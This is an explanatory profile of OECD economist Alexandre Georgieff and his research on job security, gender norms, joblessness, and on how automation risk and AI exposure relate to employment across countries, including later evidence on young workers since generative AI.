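# Alexandre Georgieff: OECD labour economist studying automation and AI

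## Who is Alexandre Georgieff, and how did he come to the OECD?

Alexandre Georgieff is a labour economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly high-income countries that produces research and policy advice. He works in its Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. Between 2021 and 2024 he published three cross-country studies of automation and artificial intelligence (AI), the first with Anna Milanez, the second with Raphaela Hyee and the third alone. These studies make up less than half of his published work. The rest covers job security, gender norms, joblessness and low pay. His most cited article is about income and housework among German couples.

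The directorate works on labour market and social policy, international migration and health, according to an OECD profile of its then director. An older brochure, OECD (2017), *OECD Work on Employment, Social Protection and International Migration*, has chapters on subjects including income inequality, the future of work, skills, pensions and child well-being. The directorate's staff also write the *OECD Employment Outlook*, an annual assessment of labour markets in the member countries, and Georgieff has become one of its regular authors.

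### From the Paris School of Economics to the OECD

A May 2017 preprint lists Georgieff's affiliation as the Paris School of Economics, and the archive record of a July 2020 article lists it as the OECD. Both of his co-authors on that article were still at the School. His publications therefore suggest that he moved between those dates, but neither document gives the month or the post he took up.

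Georgieff's degrees, including any doctorate, are unconfirmed. An unsigned profile, me.sh's *Alexandre Georgieff*, lists several degrees and earlier jobs but gives no source for any of them. The author notes in his papers confirm his affiliations with the School and the OECD but don't mention what he studied.

Georgieff wrote the 2017 preprint, a study of a French tax on layoffs, with Anthony Lepinteur, then also at the School. France introduced the Delalande tax in 1987. A private firm that laid off a permanent worker above a certain age had to pay a number of months of that worker's gross wage into the unemployment insurance system. In January 1999 the government raised the tax for workers aged 50 and over, but only in firms with more than 50 employees. In those firms, the tax for laying off someone aged 56 or 57 rose from six months' wages to twelve.

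This gave Georgieff and Lepinteur (2017), in *Partial Employment Protection and Perceived Job Security*, a ready-made comparison. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is a subtraction:

effect = (large firms after − large firms before) − (small firms after − small firms before)

Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that changed job security equally in all firms, such as the business cycle. The remaining difference is the effect of the tax, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The data came from a European household survey that interviewed the same people each year from 1994 to 2001. The French sample held 3,003 private-sector workers with permanent contracts, who rated their satisfaction with their job security from 1 to 6. Having repeated answers from each person also let the authors remove fixed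 differences between people, such as a habit of giving high scores.

In large firms, perceived job security rose by 0.11 of a standard deviation (a measure of spread) among older workers, whom the tax protected, and fell by the same amount among younger workers. About 80% of the workers in these firms were in the younger group, so the average fell by 0.07. The fall among younger workers was steepest between the ages of 45 and 48, which makes sense because a firm that expects to cut staff has a reason to dismiss a worker shortly before the tax begins to apply.

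The finding for younger workers is more solid than the one for older workers. Younger workers' layoff rate in large firms rose in 1998, the year the government announced the increase, and they felt less secure. For older workers, Georgieff and Lepinteur found that layoffs jumped in 1998, as firms acted before the higher rates came in, and then returned to their earlier level. So older workers felt safer even though their risk of layoff had not gone down. The authors suggest that people judge their security relative to their colleagues, and that older workers felt better protected because younger ones had become easier targets. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

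France was also preparing to cut the standard working week from 39 to 35 hours in firms with more than 20 employees, which could have distorted the comparison. To rule this out, the authors dropped the smallest firms. The estimate for younger workers stayed at 0.12, but the estimate for older workers fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, which the authors attributed to the smaller sample. The same comparison in Spain and Italy, which had no such reform, showed no significant effect for either group.

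The design does not capture effects on hiring, because a worker in a small firm may later find a job in a large one, and vice versa, so the authors treat their estimate of the harm to unprotected workers as a lower bound. They do not call the reform a net loss, since job security may matter more to the well-being of older workers. In the published article, Georgieff and Lepinteur (2018) kept the main conclusion that the higher tax reduced job security in the sample as a whole.

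The second early paper, *Undoing Gender with Institutions* (Lippmann, Georgieff and Senik, 2020), circulated as a Paris School of Economics working paper from 2016 and came out in *The Economic Journal* four years later. It used the 41-year division of Germany as a natural experiment, meaning a historical event that sorts people into groups much as a researcher would in a trial. East Germany pursued full employment for women and helped them to combine work and family, while West Germany had no systematic childcare and several of its policies encouraged mothers to stay at home. In 1989, 90% of East German women took part in the labour market, compared with 56% in the West.

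Lippmann and colleagues asked whether this difference outlived the institutions behind it. Sociologists had noticed in several countries that women do less housework as their share of the couple's income rises, until they earn as much as their partners. Beyond that point they tend to do more again, as if to restore the expected roles. The team found this pattern in the former West Germany but not in the former East, some 25 years after reunification. In the East, women who earned more than their husbands were also no more likely to divorce or withdraw from work.

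The authors conclude that public policy can change cultural norms. The argument depends on the two regions having been alike before the division. If women in the East already worked more, or held different views about marriage, part of the gap would predate the institutions to which the authors attribute it. Economists have nevertheless cited the article far more than his work on technology. EconPapers' *Details about Alexandre Georgieff*, a bibliographic index page, lists 92 citations for it, against 10, 7 and 2 for the three technology papers, although these are more recent.

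### Work at the OECD

Those three papers are *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* and *Artificial intelligence and employment*, both from 2021, and *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality*, from 2024. All are working papers, which the OECD describes in the series notice as preliminary results or research in progress, published to stimulate discussion. The views in them are their authors' own, and readers should not report them as the official position of the OECD or its member countries. However, the directorate's head authorises publication, and colleagues comment on drafts.

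Georgieff's other OECD work uses similar household and labour force data for different purposes. In March 2024 he completed a study of Switzerland under the supervision of Herwig Immervoll, with funding from the European Union and support from the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. It was the twelfth in an OECD series that focuses on the obstacles that keep people out of work rather than on broad categories such as age or sex. The obstacles fall into four groups: poor preparation for work (little education, skill or experience), limited capacity (bad health or care duties), weak financial incentives, and a job search that fails despite real effort.

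Switzerland has low unemployment, about 4% in 2019, but Georgieff (2024) found in *Faces of Joblessness in Switzerland* that about a quarter of working-age people had potential labour market difficulties. Half of them were out of work all year. The other half, 12% of the working-age population, were weakly attached to work, with unstable jobs, 20 or fewer hours a week, or almost no earnings. That 12% was very high by international standards, mainly because so many women were in this group. The share of women with difficulties rose from 14% at ages 25 to 29 to 30% at ages 30 to 34, whereas men became more engaged in work at around 30.

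The most common obstacle was a lack of recent work experience, which affected about 37% of those with difficulties, followed by a high partner income or other income from outside work, at about 31%. The first figure is less informative than it looks because, as Georgieff points out, having no recent experience is defined in nearly the same way as being persistently out of work. The second obstacle is linked to Swiss institutions, notably expensive childcare and high marginal taxes on a couple's second earner. About half of the people with difficulties faced at least two obstacles. For them, a programme that removes only one may show no result, even if it works as designed.

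Georgieff acknowledges that the study was a feasibility exercise. It describes who faces which obstacles but does not estimate how many people would work if a given obstacle disappeared. More than 13% of potential adult respondents had not answered the personal questionnaire, and they tended to be less educated and earn less than those who had. To adjust for this, Georgieff gave more weight to respondents who resembled them.

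In 2025 he co-wrote *Low-wage employment in France* with Barreto, Carcillo and five others. The report started from a French fear of "smicardisation", in which more and more workers end up on the national minimum wage, known as the SMIC. They found that many workers earn close to the minimum wage partly because it is high compared with other countries. They traced low wages more to workers' low skills than to their firms or sectors, so they recommended education and training, which take a long time to work.

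They also found potential low-wage traps, in which a low-paid worker's household keeps little of a pay rise because taxes and contributions go up and means-tested benefits go down. These traps are particularly significant in France. But when the authors followed individuals over time, they found that climbing the wage ladder was no harder there than in the other countries they selected.

Georgieff's role in the *Employment Outlook* is more recent. Sandrine Cazes, Sébastien Martin and Andrea Salvatori were lead authors on the opening chapter of OECD (2024), which reviews jobs and wages across the OECD. The foreword of OECD (2025) named Georgieff and Martin for that chapter, and the two wrote it again for the July 2026 edition. According to OECD (2026), Georgieff also wrote Chapter 6 of that edition alone. He was the first contact on the accompanying note about France, OECD (2026), so he was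 still at the OECD in mid-2026.

Georgieff returned to AI in the 2026 opening chapter, OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026), though only as one topic among several. He and Martin report that unemployment across the OECD remained low, at 4.9% in May 2026, but that in many cases young people entering the labour market had become more likely to be unemployed. They judge that recent advances in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, appear to have played a limited role so far. The gap in unemployment between young graduates and the working-age population had been widening since before the pandemic in every country they analysed. That trend began before the models were widely used, so they cannot have started it, but they could have added to it in the last few years. Georgieff and Martin put more weight on the general weakening of labour markets and on long-term changes in technology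 and skill needs.

### Terms in the work on automation and AI

Much cross-country research on technology and jobs relies on PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers how often they do particular tasks. Researchers can use it to compare the work people do, which can differ greatly between countries even when the job title is the same. An office clerk in one country may spend the day on routine forms, while a clerk in another may spend it dealing with customers.

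Automation risk and AI exposure are easy to confuse. Automation risk is the estimated share of jobs in an occupation or country that existing technology could largely take over. AI exposure measures how much an occupation relies on abilities in which AI has made progress. A high exposure score does not imply that the job will soon disappear, or even that anyone in it uses AI. For example, a translator may work in a highly exposed occupation without ever using an AI tool.

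Whether exposure raises or lowers employment depends on which of two opposing effects is larger. The substitution effect is the fall in demand for workers when a technology does their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers when the technology lowers costs and output grows. Suppose a tool cuts the labour needed to translate each page by 20%. A translation agency with unchanged orders then needs 20% fewer hours of work. If lower prices bring in 25% more orders, it needs as many hours as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and if orders grow by more than that, it has to hire.

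## What happened to the jobs that were said to be at high risk of automation?

Georgieff's first OECD study of technology, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), checked an earlier forecast by examining whether the countries and occupations that looked most at risk in 2012 had lost jobs by 2019. His co-author, Anna Milanez, is a labour market economist in the same directorate and has a doctorate from Harvard. She had previously worked on tax at the OECD, including how to tax people in non-standard jobs, and her OECD speaker profile lists her as the leader of the automation project. According to a later OECD profile, she has also led case studies on AI in the workplace and a survey of employers about algorithmic management tools.

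### From 47% to 14%

The best-known forecast came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019) explain the method in *Behind the headline number*. Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations and, with a group of machine learning experts, labelled each by whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, judging 37 to be fully automatable. They then fitted a statistical model to predict these labels from nine features of each occupation, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation that scored 0.7 or more as high risk.

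The share of jobs counted as high risk depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold. Coelli and Borland calculated that a threshold of 0.5 would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and a threshold of 0.9 only 31%. Frey and Osborne meant the figure to measure what technology could do, and did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate.

Rating whole occupations treats everyone with the same job title alike. If bookkeepers score above 0.7, even one who spends half the week advising clients counts as high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Taking account of the tasks individual workers did, they estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk.

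Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, refined the method and extended it to 32 countries. They started from the Oxford experts' labels but estimated the risk of individual jobs from workers' answers in PIAAC, the OECD's skills survey. They used the Canadian sample because its occupation codes were more detailed, according to conference slides of the same title (Quintini, 2019). On average, 14% of jobs had a risk above 70%, which OECD (2018) publicised as one job in seven. Another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, which the OECD called a risk of significant change. The high-risk share in the United States was 10%.

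Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers explain the drop from 47% to 9%. They think the survey's 39 broad occupation groups and limited list of tasks blur real differences between occupations. This pulls scores towards the middle, so fewer jobs pass the 70% mark. Nedelkoska and Quintini partly met this objection by using finer occupation codes, and their US figure was still far below 47%. But they relied on the same survey questions, so some of the reduction may come from the data rather than the work people do.

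### The test: 21 countries and 38 occupations

Georgieff and Milanez matched Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores, which describe jobs as they were in 2012, to labour force surveys for 38 occupations in 21 countries, and followed employment to 2019. According to the accompanying policy brief, the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in the Slovak Republic, and from 1.1% among chief executives, senior officials and legislators to 50.1% among food preparation assistants. Even in the riskiest occupation, then, about half of the jobs were not at high risk. The "high-risk occupations" in the headline results are the riskier half of the 38.

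At the country level, the authors found no sign of net job destruction. Total employment grew in all 21 countries, and it did not grow more slowly where the average risk was higher, even after they controlled for differences in wealth, taxes, product market regulation and labour market institutions and policies. Hyee reports in *Technological change and the labour market*, a later OECD review, that employment grew faster in the countries at higher risk. Countries that added more industrial robots did not see slower job growth either. These results are reassuring, but a sample of 21 countries is small enough that a moderate effect of automation could easily go unnoticed.

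Across occupations, however, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half and by 18% in the other half. Only a few occupations shrank. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among other clerical support workers. It also fell among sales workers, metal and machinery workers, handicraft and printing workers, skilled agricultural workers, and skilled forestry, fishing and hunting workers. The OECD described all of these occupations as high-risk, although sales workers were just below the average in its own ranking.

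Both results can be true because the country comparison concerns the total number of jobs, while the occupation comparison concerns which jobs make up that total. The productivity effect may create jobs in different occupations from those where machines replaced people. If automation makes a factory's goods cheaper, for example, customers may spend what they save on restaurant meals or private lessons. Georgieff and Milanez found suggestive support for this explanation, since labour productivity rose more in the countries at higher risk.

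The 12-point gap between 6% and 18% therefore does not measure the share of jobs lost to automation. Automation elsewhere may have caused part of the growth in the safer half.

### What the averages hide

The average growth of employment was 12% or 8.4%, depending on how one counts. The 12% gives each of the 38 occupations the same weight, however many people work in it. The 8.4% weights them by size. A made-up country with two occupations shows how the figures come apart:

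- 800 people work in an occupation that grows by 6%, which adds 48 jobs.
- 200 people work in an occupation that grows by 18%, which adds 36 jobs.

The simple average of the two growth rates is 12%. But the country has gained 84 jobs on a base of 1,000, which is 8.4%.

In Finland, employment in the average occupation fell by 2%, while total employment grew by 3.3%. The 6% and 18% also give every occupation equal weight, so they describe the typical occupation rather than the typical worker. A small group such as skilled forestry, fishing and hunting workers counts for as much as all sales workers.

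Food preparation assistants are the clearest exception to the pattern. They had the highest risk of automation, yet their employment grew faster than that of every other occupation except information and communications technology professionals, whose employment grew by 51.3%. Assemblers had the third-highest risk, and their employment also grew faster than average. A risk score reflects what machines could do but leaves out whether a machine would be cheaper than the worker and whether customers want more of what the worker makes. Either factor can outweigh what is technically possible.

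### Job tenure and workers with little education

Georgieff and Milanez also looked at job tenure, the time a worker has spent with the same employer. They adjusted it for age, because an ageing workforce has longer tenure on average. For every additional 10 percentage points of automation risk, tenure in an occupation fell by a further 0.80 percentage points, or about one month over the seven years. The effect was strongest among older workers, whose job security Georgieff had earlier studied in France.

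A month is not much, but rapid job growth, the obvious harmless explanation, does not fit well. Growth lowers average tenure because new recruits start from zero, and the riskier occupations were growing more slowly than the others.

In 2012, 74% of low-educated workers were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 53% of middle-educated workers and 13% of highly educated workers. Even so, the employment rate of the low-educated did not fall behind, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points on average.

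The employment rate of low-educated people stayed stable because their number fell along with the number of them who had jobs. If 60 out of 100 people have jobs and the numbers fall to 54 out of 90, the rate is still 60%. The stable rate therefore doesn't show that automation had no effect on these workers. The share of low-educated workers who worked in the six riskiest occupations also rose by 5.9% between 2012 and 2019. If the number of low-educated people stops falling as fast as the number of jobs open to them, their employment rate will drop.

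The authors concluded that "anxiety around a jobless future may be overblown", as quoted in Ellen Marrison's summary of the paper. They were more concerned about people with little education. They also warned that the pandemic, then under way, might speed up automation as companies tried to reduce contact between workers. They recommended retraining, social protection and better preparation of young people for skilled jobs.

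### Could something other than automation explain the gap?

The study period began in the aftermath of the global financial crisis, and some of the job growth up to 2019 was recovery. The countries that had lost the most jobs in the crisis also gained the most afterwards. This rebound could have hidden the damage from automation if those countries had also been the ones at highest risk, but Georgieff and Milanez found that they were not.

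That answers the objection for countries but not for occupations. Some occupations may have lost more jobs than others in the crisis and then recovered more strongly. If manual jobs were hit hardest, the recovery would have made the gap between the two halves look smaller than it was.

A bigger problem is that the evidence is only correlational. Trade, ageing and changes in what people buy can also hold back employment on farms and in factories. The authors describe their country results as consistent with an explanation based on productivity and call for further research. They go further on occupations, concluding that automation has worsened the employment prospects of some workers, but a difference in growth between two groups of occupations cannot establish that by itself.

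Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. On the probabilities alone, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. When they added a much older classification, which divides jobs into routine and non-routine, and into manual and cognitive, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Routine cognitive jobs, mainly in offices and sales, had grown by about 1%, against 11% to 12% for the other groups. The forecast had mostly picked up a decline in routine office work that economists already knew about, and the OECD's scores may have done the same.

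Studies of machines that firms have installed are more direct evidence. Hyee cites one by Doorley and colleagues (2023), which found that robots had only small negative effects on employment in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018. The effects on wages were stronger, and the losses were concentrated in the bottom half of the wage distribution.

The scores also depend on the judgement of the experts in Oxford. Coelli and Borland point out that the group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interpreting records and giving advice. The experts also had to assume that all the necessary data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many jobs. People who build a technology may also overestimate what it will do. Nedelkoska and Quintini built on these labels, so any errors in them carry over into the 14%.

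The OECD's brief does not discuss this criticism, but its results partly address it. If the risk labels had been worthless, employment in the riskier half of occupations would probably not have grown so much more slowly. The OECD describes its estimates as good predictors of employment growth, which is fair for the ranking of occupations. The results don't support the 14% figure itself, because the ranking could be right whether the share of jobs at risk is 9%, 14% or 47%.

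### Later tests of the forecasts

Other researchers have since made similar comparisons, mostly with Frey and Osborne's scores, and found a weaker link between risk and employment than the gap between 6% and 18% suggests. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2022), a US think tank, compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2021. The correlation between higher risk and job loss was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk on ITIF's list, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a research paper from the European Union's vocational training agency, found that occupations once labelled fully automatable were more likely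 to grow slowly or shrink, but their average rate of decline was just 2%.

An Australian study, *The time-less threat of automation* (2024), is more awkward for Georgieff and Milanez because it included the OECD's own scores. It compared five measures of risk with employment change between 2011 and 2021 in five sectors, including manufacturing, finance and public services. Frey and Osborne's measure had no significant link with employment change in any of them. The OECD's high-risk measure had a significant link only in finance and insurance. The two studies could both be right, because looking within sectors leaves out the movement of jobs between them, which may be much of the adjustment. But a measure that predicts job growth across 21 countries may still be of little use in a single industry.

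The most recent test covers the pandemic and the arrival of generative AI. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, grouped 70 US occupations by Frey and Osborne's scores and compared employment in 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group.

Models account for most of the difference between the moderate-risk group and the high-risk group, which did better. Employment in this small occupation rose by 131%, and the average gives it as much weight as any other. Without it, the high-risk average would be about −6% as well. At the other extreme, employment of telemarketers fell by 51%. The direction agrees with Georgieff and Milanez, although the authors say their figures do not prove that automation or AI caused the changes.

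Frey and Osborne also assumed in their 2013 scores that machines would struggle with creative and social tasks, and they gave writers and authors a probability of automation of under 4%. Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has since removed much of that obstacle. In 2024 data on how people used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, writing was among the work to which AI was most applicable.

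## Did employment fall where jobs were more exposed to AI?

After studying automation in general, Georgieff turned to AI. In *Artificial intelligence and employment*, Georgieff and Hyee (2021) examined whether the occupations most exposed to AI had lost jobs between 2012 and 2019. Across 23 countries, they found no clear link between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations with high computer use, however, employment grew faster in those more exposed to AI.

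Raphaela Hyee, Georgieff's colleague at the OECD, wrote *Technological change and the labour market*, the review that covers the European evidence on robots. She and Georgieff wrote their paper for the OECD's programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which studies how AI is spreading and what it means for workers. The German labour ministry funds the programme, and Stijn Broecke supervised the project. The working paper came out in December 2021, and a journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, followed in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2022.

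### How the exposure score works

Georgieff and Hyee had no comprehensive data on which firms used AI, so they adapted a score that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had built for the United States. The score compares what AI can do with the abilities that people need at work. Another option is to count job adverts that ask for AI skills, but these may not appear in the occupation whose work AI is changing. For example, an insurance company that automates part of its clerks' work will probably hire AI specialists, not clerks who know machine learning.

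The original score starts from nine AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games like chess. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, had collected test results for each, and Felten and colleagues turned these into a measure of progress between 2010 and 2015. They took 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and night vision, from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each application, they asked 200 online gig workers which of these abilities it could help with. AI's progress in an ability is the sum of its progress in the nine applications, each multiplied by the share of workers who said that application could help with the ability.

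O*NET also rates how much each US occupation relies on each ability. To cover other countries, Georgieff and Hyee replaced those ratings with workers' answers about 33 tasks in PIAAC. They decided whether each ability was indispensable to each task (for example, whether teaching people requires oral comprehension) and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. An occupation gets a high rating for an ability if its workers often do tasks that need it. Georgieff and Hyee combined these ratings with AI's progress in each ability to score each of 36 occupations in each country, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

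To illustrate the arithmetic before rescaling with invented numbers, suppose there are only two applications, and AI's progress is 0.8 in strategy games and 0.5 in translation.

- **Information ordering:** 60% of respondents link this ability to strategy games and 40% to translation. AI's progress in it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.
- **Manual dexterity:** 10% link this ability to strategy games and nobody links it to translation. AI's progress in it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
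- **A clerk** uses information ordering with a frequency of 0.9 and dexterity with a frequency of 0.2. The clerk's exposure is 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.63.
- **A cleaner** has the opposite pattern, so the cleaner's exposure is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.08 ≈ 0.21.

The average exposure score ranges from 0.26 for cleaners and helpers to 0.87 for business professionals. Countries differ much less, from 0.52 in Lithuania to 0.72 in Finland. The scores only show which occupations are more exposed than others, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that AI can do 87% of the job.

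This ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking for automation risk. In 2012, 82% of highly educated workers were in the more exposed half of occupations, compared with 16% of low-educated workers. Food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of automation, have the third-lowest exposure to AI.

The score has some weak points. The gig workers who linked applications to abilities were not necessarily experts on AI. The score also leaves out 17 of the 52 abilities, all physical or sensory, such as reaction time and peripheral vision, because no PIAAC task requires them. As a check, the authors used the O*NET ratings instead, assuming that jobs elsewhere need the same abilities as in the United States, and got a similar ranking.

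Drivers score below average for exposure to AI, although people often name them as likely to lose work to it. The score connects AI to jobs only through abilities, and driving is mostly physical work, which the authors class as robotics. AI overlaps with route planning and recognising distant objects, but these are a small part of the job. AI may well be essential to driverless cars, but the score does not capture AI that works by improving another technology. The abilities missing from the score do not seem to explain the low result, since drivers also score below average on the O*NET version.

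### Exposure and employment from 2012 to 2019

The authors compared exposure with employment growth using this equation:

Yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βAIᵢⱼ + γXᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Y is the percentage change in employment in occupation i and country j between 2012 and 2019, and AI is the exposure score. The term α gives each country its own baseline, so the equation compares occupations within the same country. X stands for other influences: exposure to software, robots and trade; how easily firms could move the work abroad; and the broad occupational group. The last term, u, is what the equation leaves unexplained. The key number is β, the difference in employment growth associated with a difference in exposure.

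The main sample excludes IT professionals and IT technicians. Some of these workers develop AI, so their numbers may have grown because firms were building the technology. Adding them back did not change the results.

Across all occupations, employment grew faster in those more exposed to AI, but this link lost statistical significance when the authors added any of the controls except the one for offshoring. The link may largely reflect the same pattern as in the automation study, where employment grew by 6% in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation and 18% in the other half. Professional jobs grew faster than manual ones, and they also score higher on AI exposure.

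The link was clearer in the third of the sample with the highest computer use, where one standard deviation more exposure to AI went with 5.7 percentage points more employment growth. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10.5 points, but it remained significant and became larger with all the controls. There was no significant link in either of the other thirds.

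Georgieff and Hyee suggest that people with good digital skills can use AI effectively and move on to work that it cannot do. They cite research on stock analysts, who shifted their attention from companies with plenty of data, where AI forecasts well, to companies where they had to talk to managers and suppliers. Employment then rises if the productivity effect outweighs the substitution effect. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the work of weaving, yet the number of weavers increased because people bought so much more cloth.

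Recruitment of AI specialists cannot explain the result, because in the average occupation only 0.24% of US job adverts and 0.14% of British ones listed AI skills in 2019.

It is harder to rule out that these occupations grew for unrelated reasons. In Britain and the United States, the exposed occupations that grew were managerial and various professional ones, while employment of clerks and teachers, who were less exposed, grew little or fell. Demand for managers and engineers could have risen without AI. Controlling for broad occupational group partly deals with this, because it compares professionals with other professionals. The study also divided occupations by pay and by how much creative or social work they involve, and found no pattern as clear. So computer use is probably not just a stand-in for high pay, although trying several divisions makes it more likely that one will show a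 clear pattern by chance.

### Working hours and alternative measures

Where computer use was low, weekly hours fell more in jobs that were more exposed to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall 0.60 percentage points larger, or 13 minutes by the authors' calculation. This came from a rise in part-time work, including among people who wanted more hours, so the shorter hours do not look like the workers' choice.

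The evidence for this is weak. The link loses statistical significance in comparisons within broad occupational groups or with the O*NET version of the score. The working paper calls the result "weakly robust" to the full controls and alternative measures, while the journal version calls it "not robust".

The authors repeated the employment analysis with two other measures of exposure. Webb (2020) compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions. Tolan and colleagues (2021) used the amount of research on different AI problems and asked experts, not gig workers, to link these problems to human abilities. For each measure, the table shows the link between exposure and employment growth without the additional controls.

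| Measure | Low computer use | Medium computer use | High computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieff and Hyee | Not significant | Not significant | Positive |
| Webb | Negative | Not significant | Positive |
| Tolan and colleagues | Negative | Negative | Not significant |

Where computer use is low, both alternative measures link exposure to slower job growth, but neither links it significantly to working hours. The working paper mentions the slower job growth, but the journal version discusses only the employment results for high computer use. On all three measures, the estimate rises steadily from low to high computer use. That pattern is better supported than the 5.7-point figure, which depends on one score.

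### What the study could not measure

The score doesn't measure whether firms use AI, so workers who do the same tasks in two countries get the same score even if firms use AI in only one of them. The study therefore shows how employment changed in jobs that AI might affect, but it cannot isolate what happened when employers began to use it.

The measure of AI progress also stops in 2015, and the employment data stop in 2019, before generative AI came into wide use. Between 2010 and 2015, AI progressed most in information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed, while written expression, oral comprehension and originality were all in the lower half of the list of abilities. Large language models have since become much better at writing and conversation, so a score built today could rank occupations differently.

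Green (2023) gave the same warning in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, an OECD review that reproduced Georgieff and Hyee's chart of AI progress. Green found little evidence of significant job losses up to then, but noted that firms might be reducing staff slowly by not replacing people who left.

The task data are old too, mostly from 2012. The OECD does not appear to have repeated the 2021 employment analysis with newer PIAAC data. A later paper listed on its *AI and work* page uses PIAAC and a European survey of working conditions to study AI exposure between roughly 2011 and 2024, but it covers how employers organise work, not how many people they employ.

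### Young workers since the arrival of generative AI

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of assisting the worker, and they remained when technology firms were excluded.

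This does not contradict the finding of no clear link up to 2019, because the technology and the period are different, and Georgieff and Hyee counted workers of all ages together. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, a 16% fall among them reduces its total employment by only 1.6%. But the payroll data fit poorly with Georgieff and Hyee's explanation, because young people in jobs such as software development and customer service tend to have good digital skills, which should have protected them.

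The OECD doubts that AI is causing young people's difficulties, partly because of the timing that Georgieff and Martin noted in their 2026 chapter. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) adds that young people are usually among the first to suffer when hiring slows. This argument is less convincing against the payroll study, which compares young people in different occupations, because a general slowdown would explain the gap between those occupations only if it hit the exposed ones harder.

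Danish data help separate exposure from adoption. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% further below its earlier trend than at firms that had not adopted AI. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than more layoffs, and it was largest in exposed occupations. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which employ too few people to change the national total.

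Danish industries with high exposure to AI also lost jobs, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. A study that relied on exposure alone could therefore greatly overstate the job losses caused by AI. The comparison of firms also has a weakness, because a firm that already planned to hire less may have been more inclined to try AI.

Evidence from France and Ireland also points to weaker hiring. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. According to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*, Ireland's finance department found significantly weaker job growth in the most exposed sectors, with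 young workers particularly affected.

### What employers and workers report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

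The OECD has asked similar questions in its own surveys. The first round, in 2022, covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The 2026 round reached over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in more sectors. The OECD puts the number of countries at 13 on its survey page and 14 in its brief on the results. That brief, *The employment impact of AI*, came out in December 2026 and reports no widespread displacement by AI. It identifies a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and those at large employers. The risk at large employers contrasts with Denmark, where only the smaller adopters fell behind.

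According to a Russian newspaper report on the preliminary results, Коммерсантъ's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to layoffs"), 39% of employers that used AI had added staff over the previous year and 11% had cut staff. Among employers that did not use AI, 12% had cut staff. This doesn't show that AI was harmless, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it.

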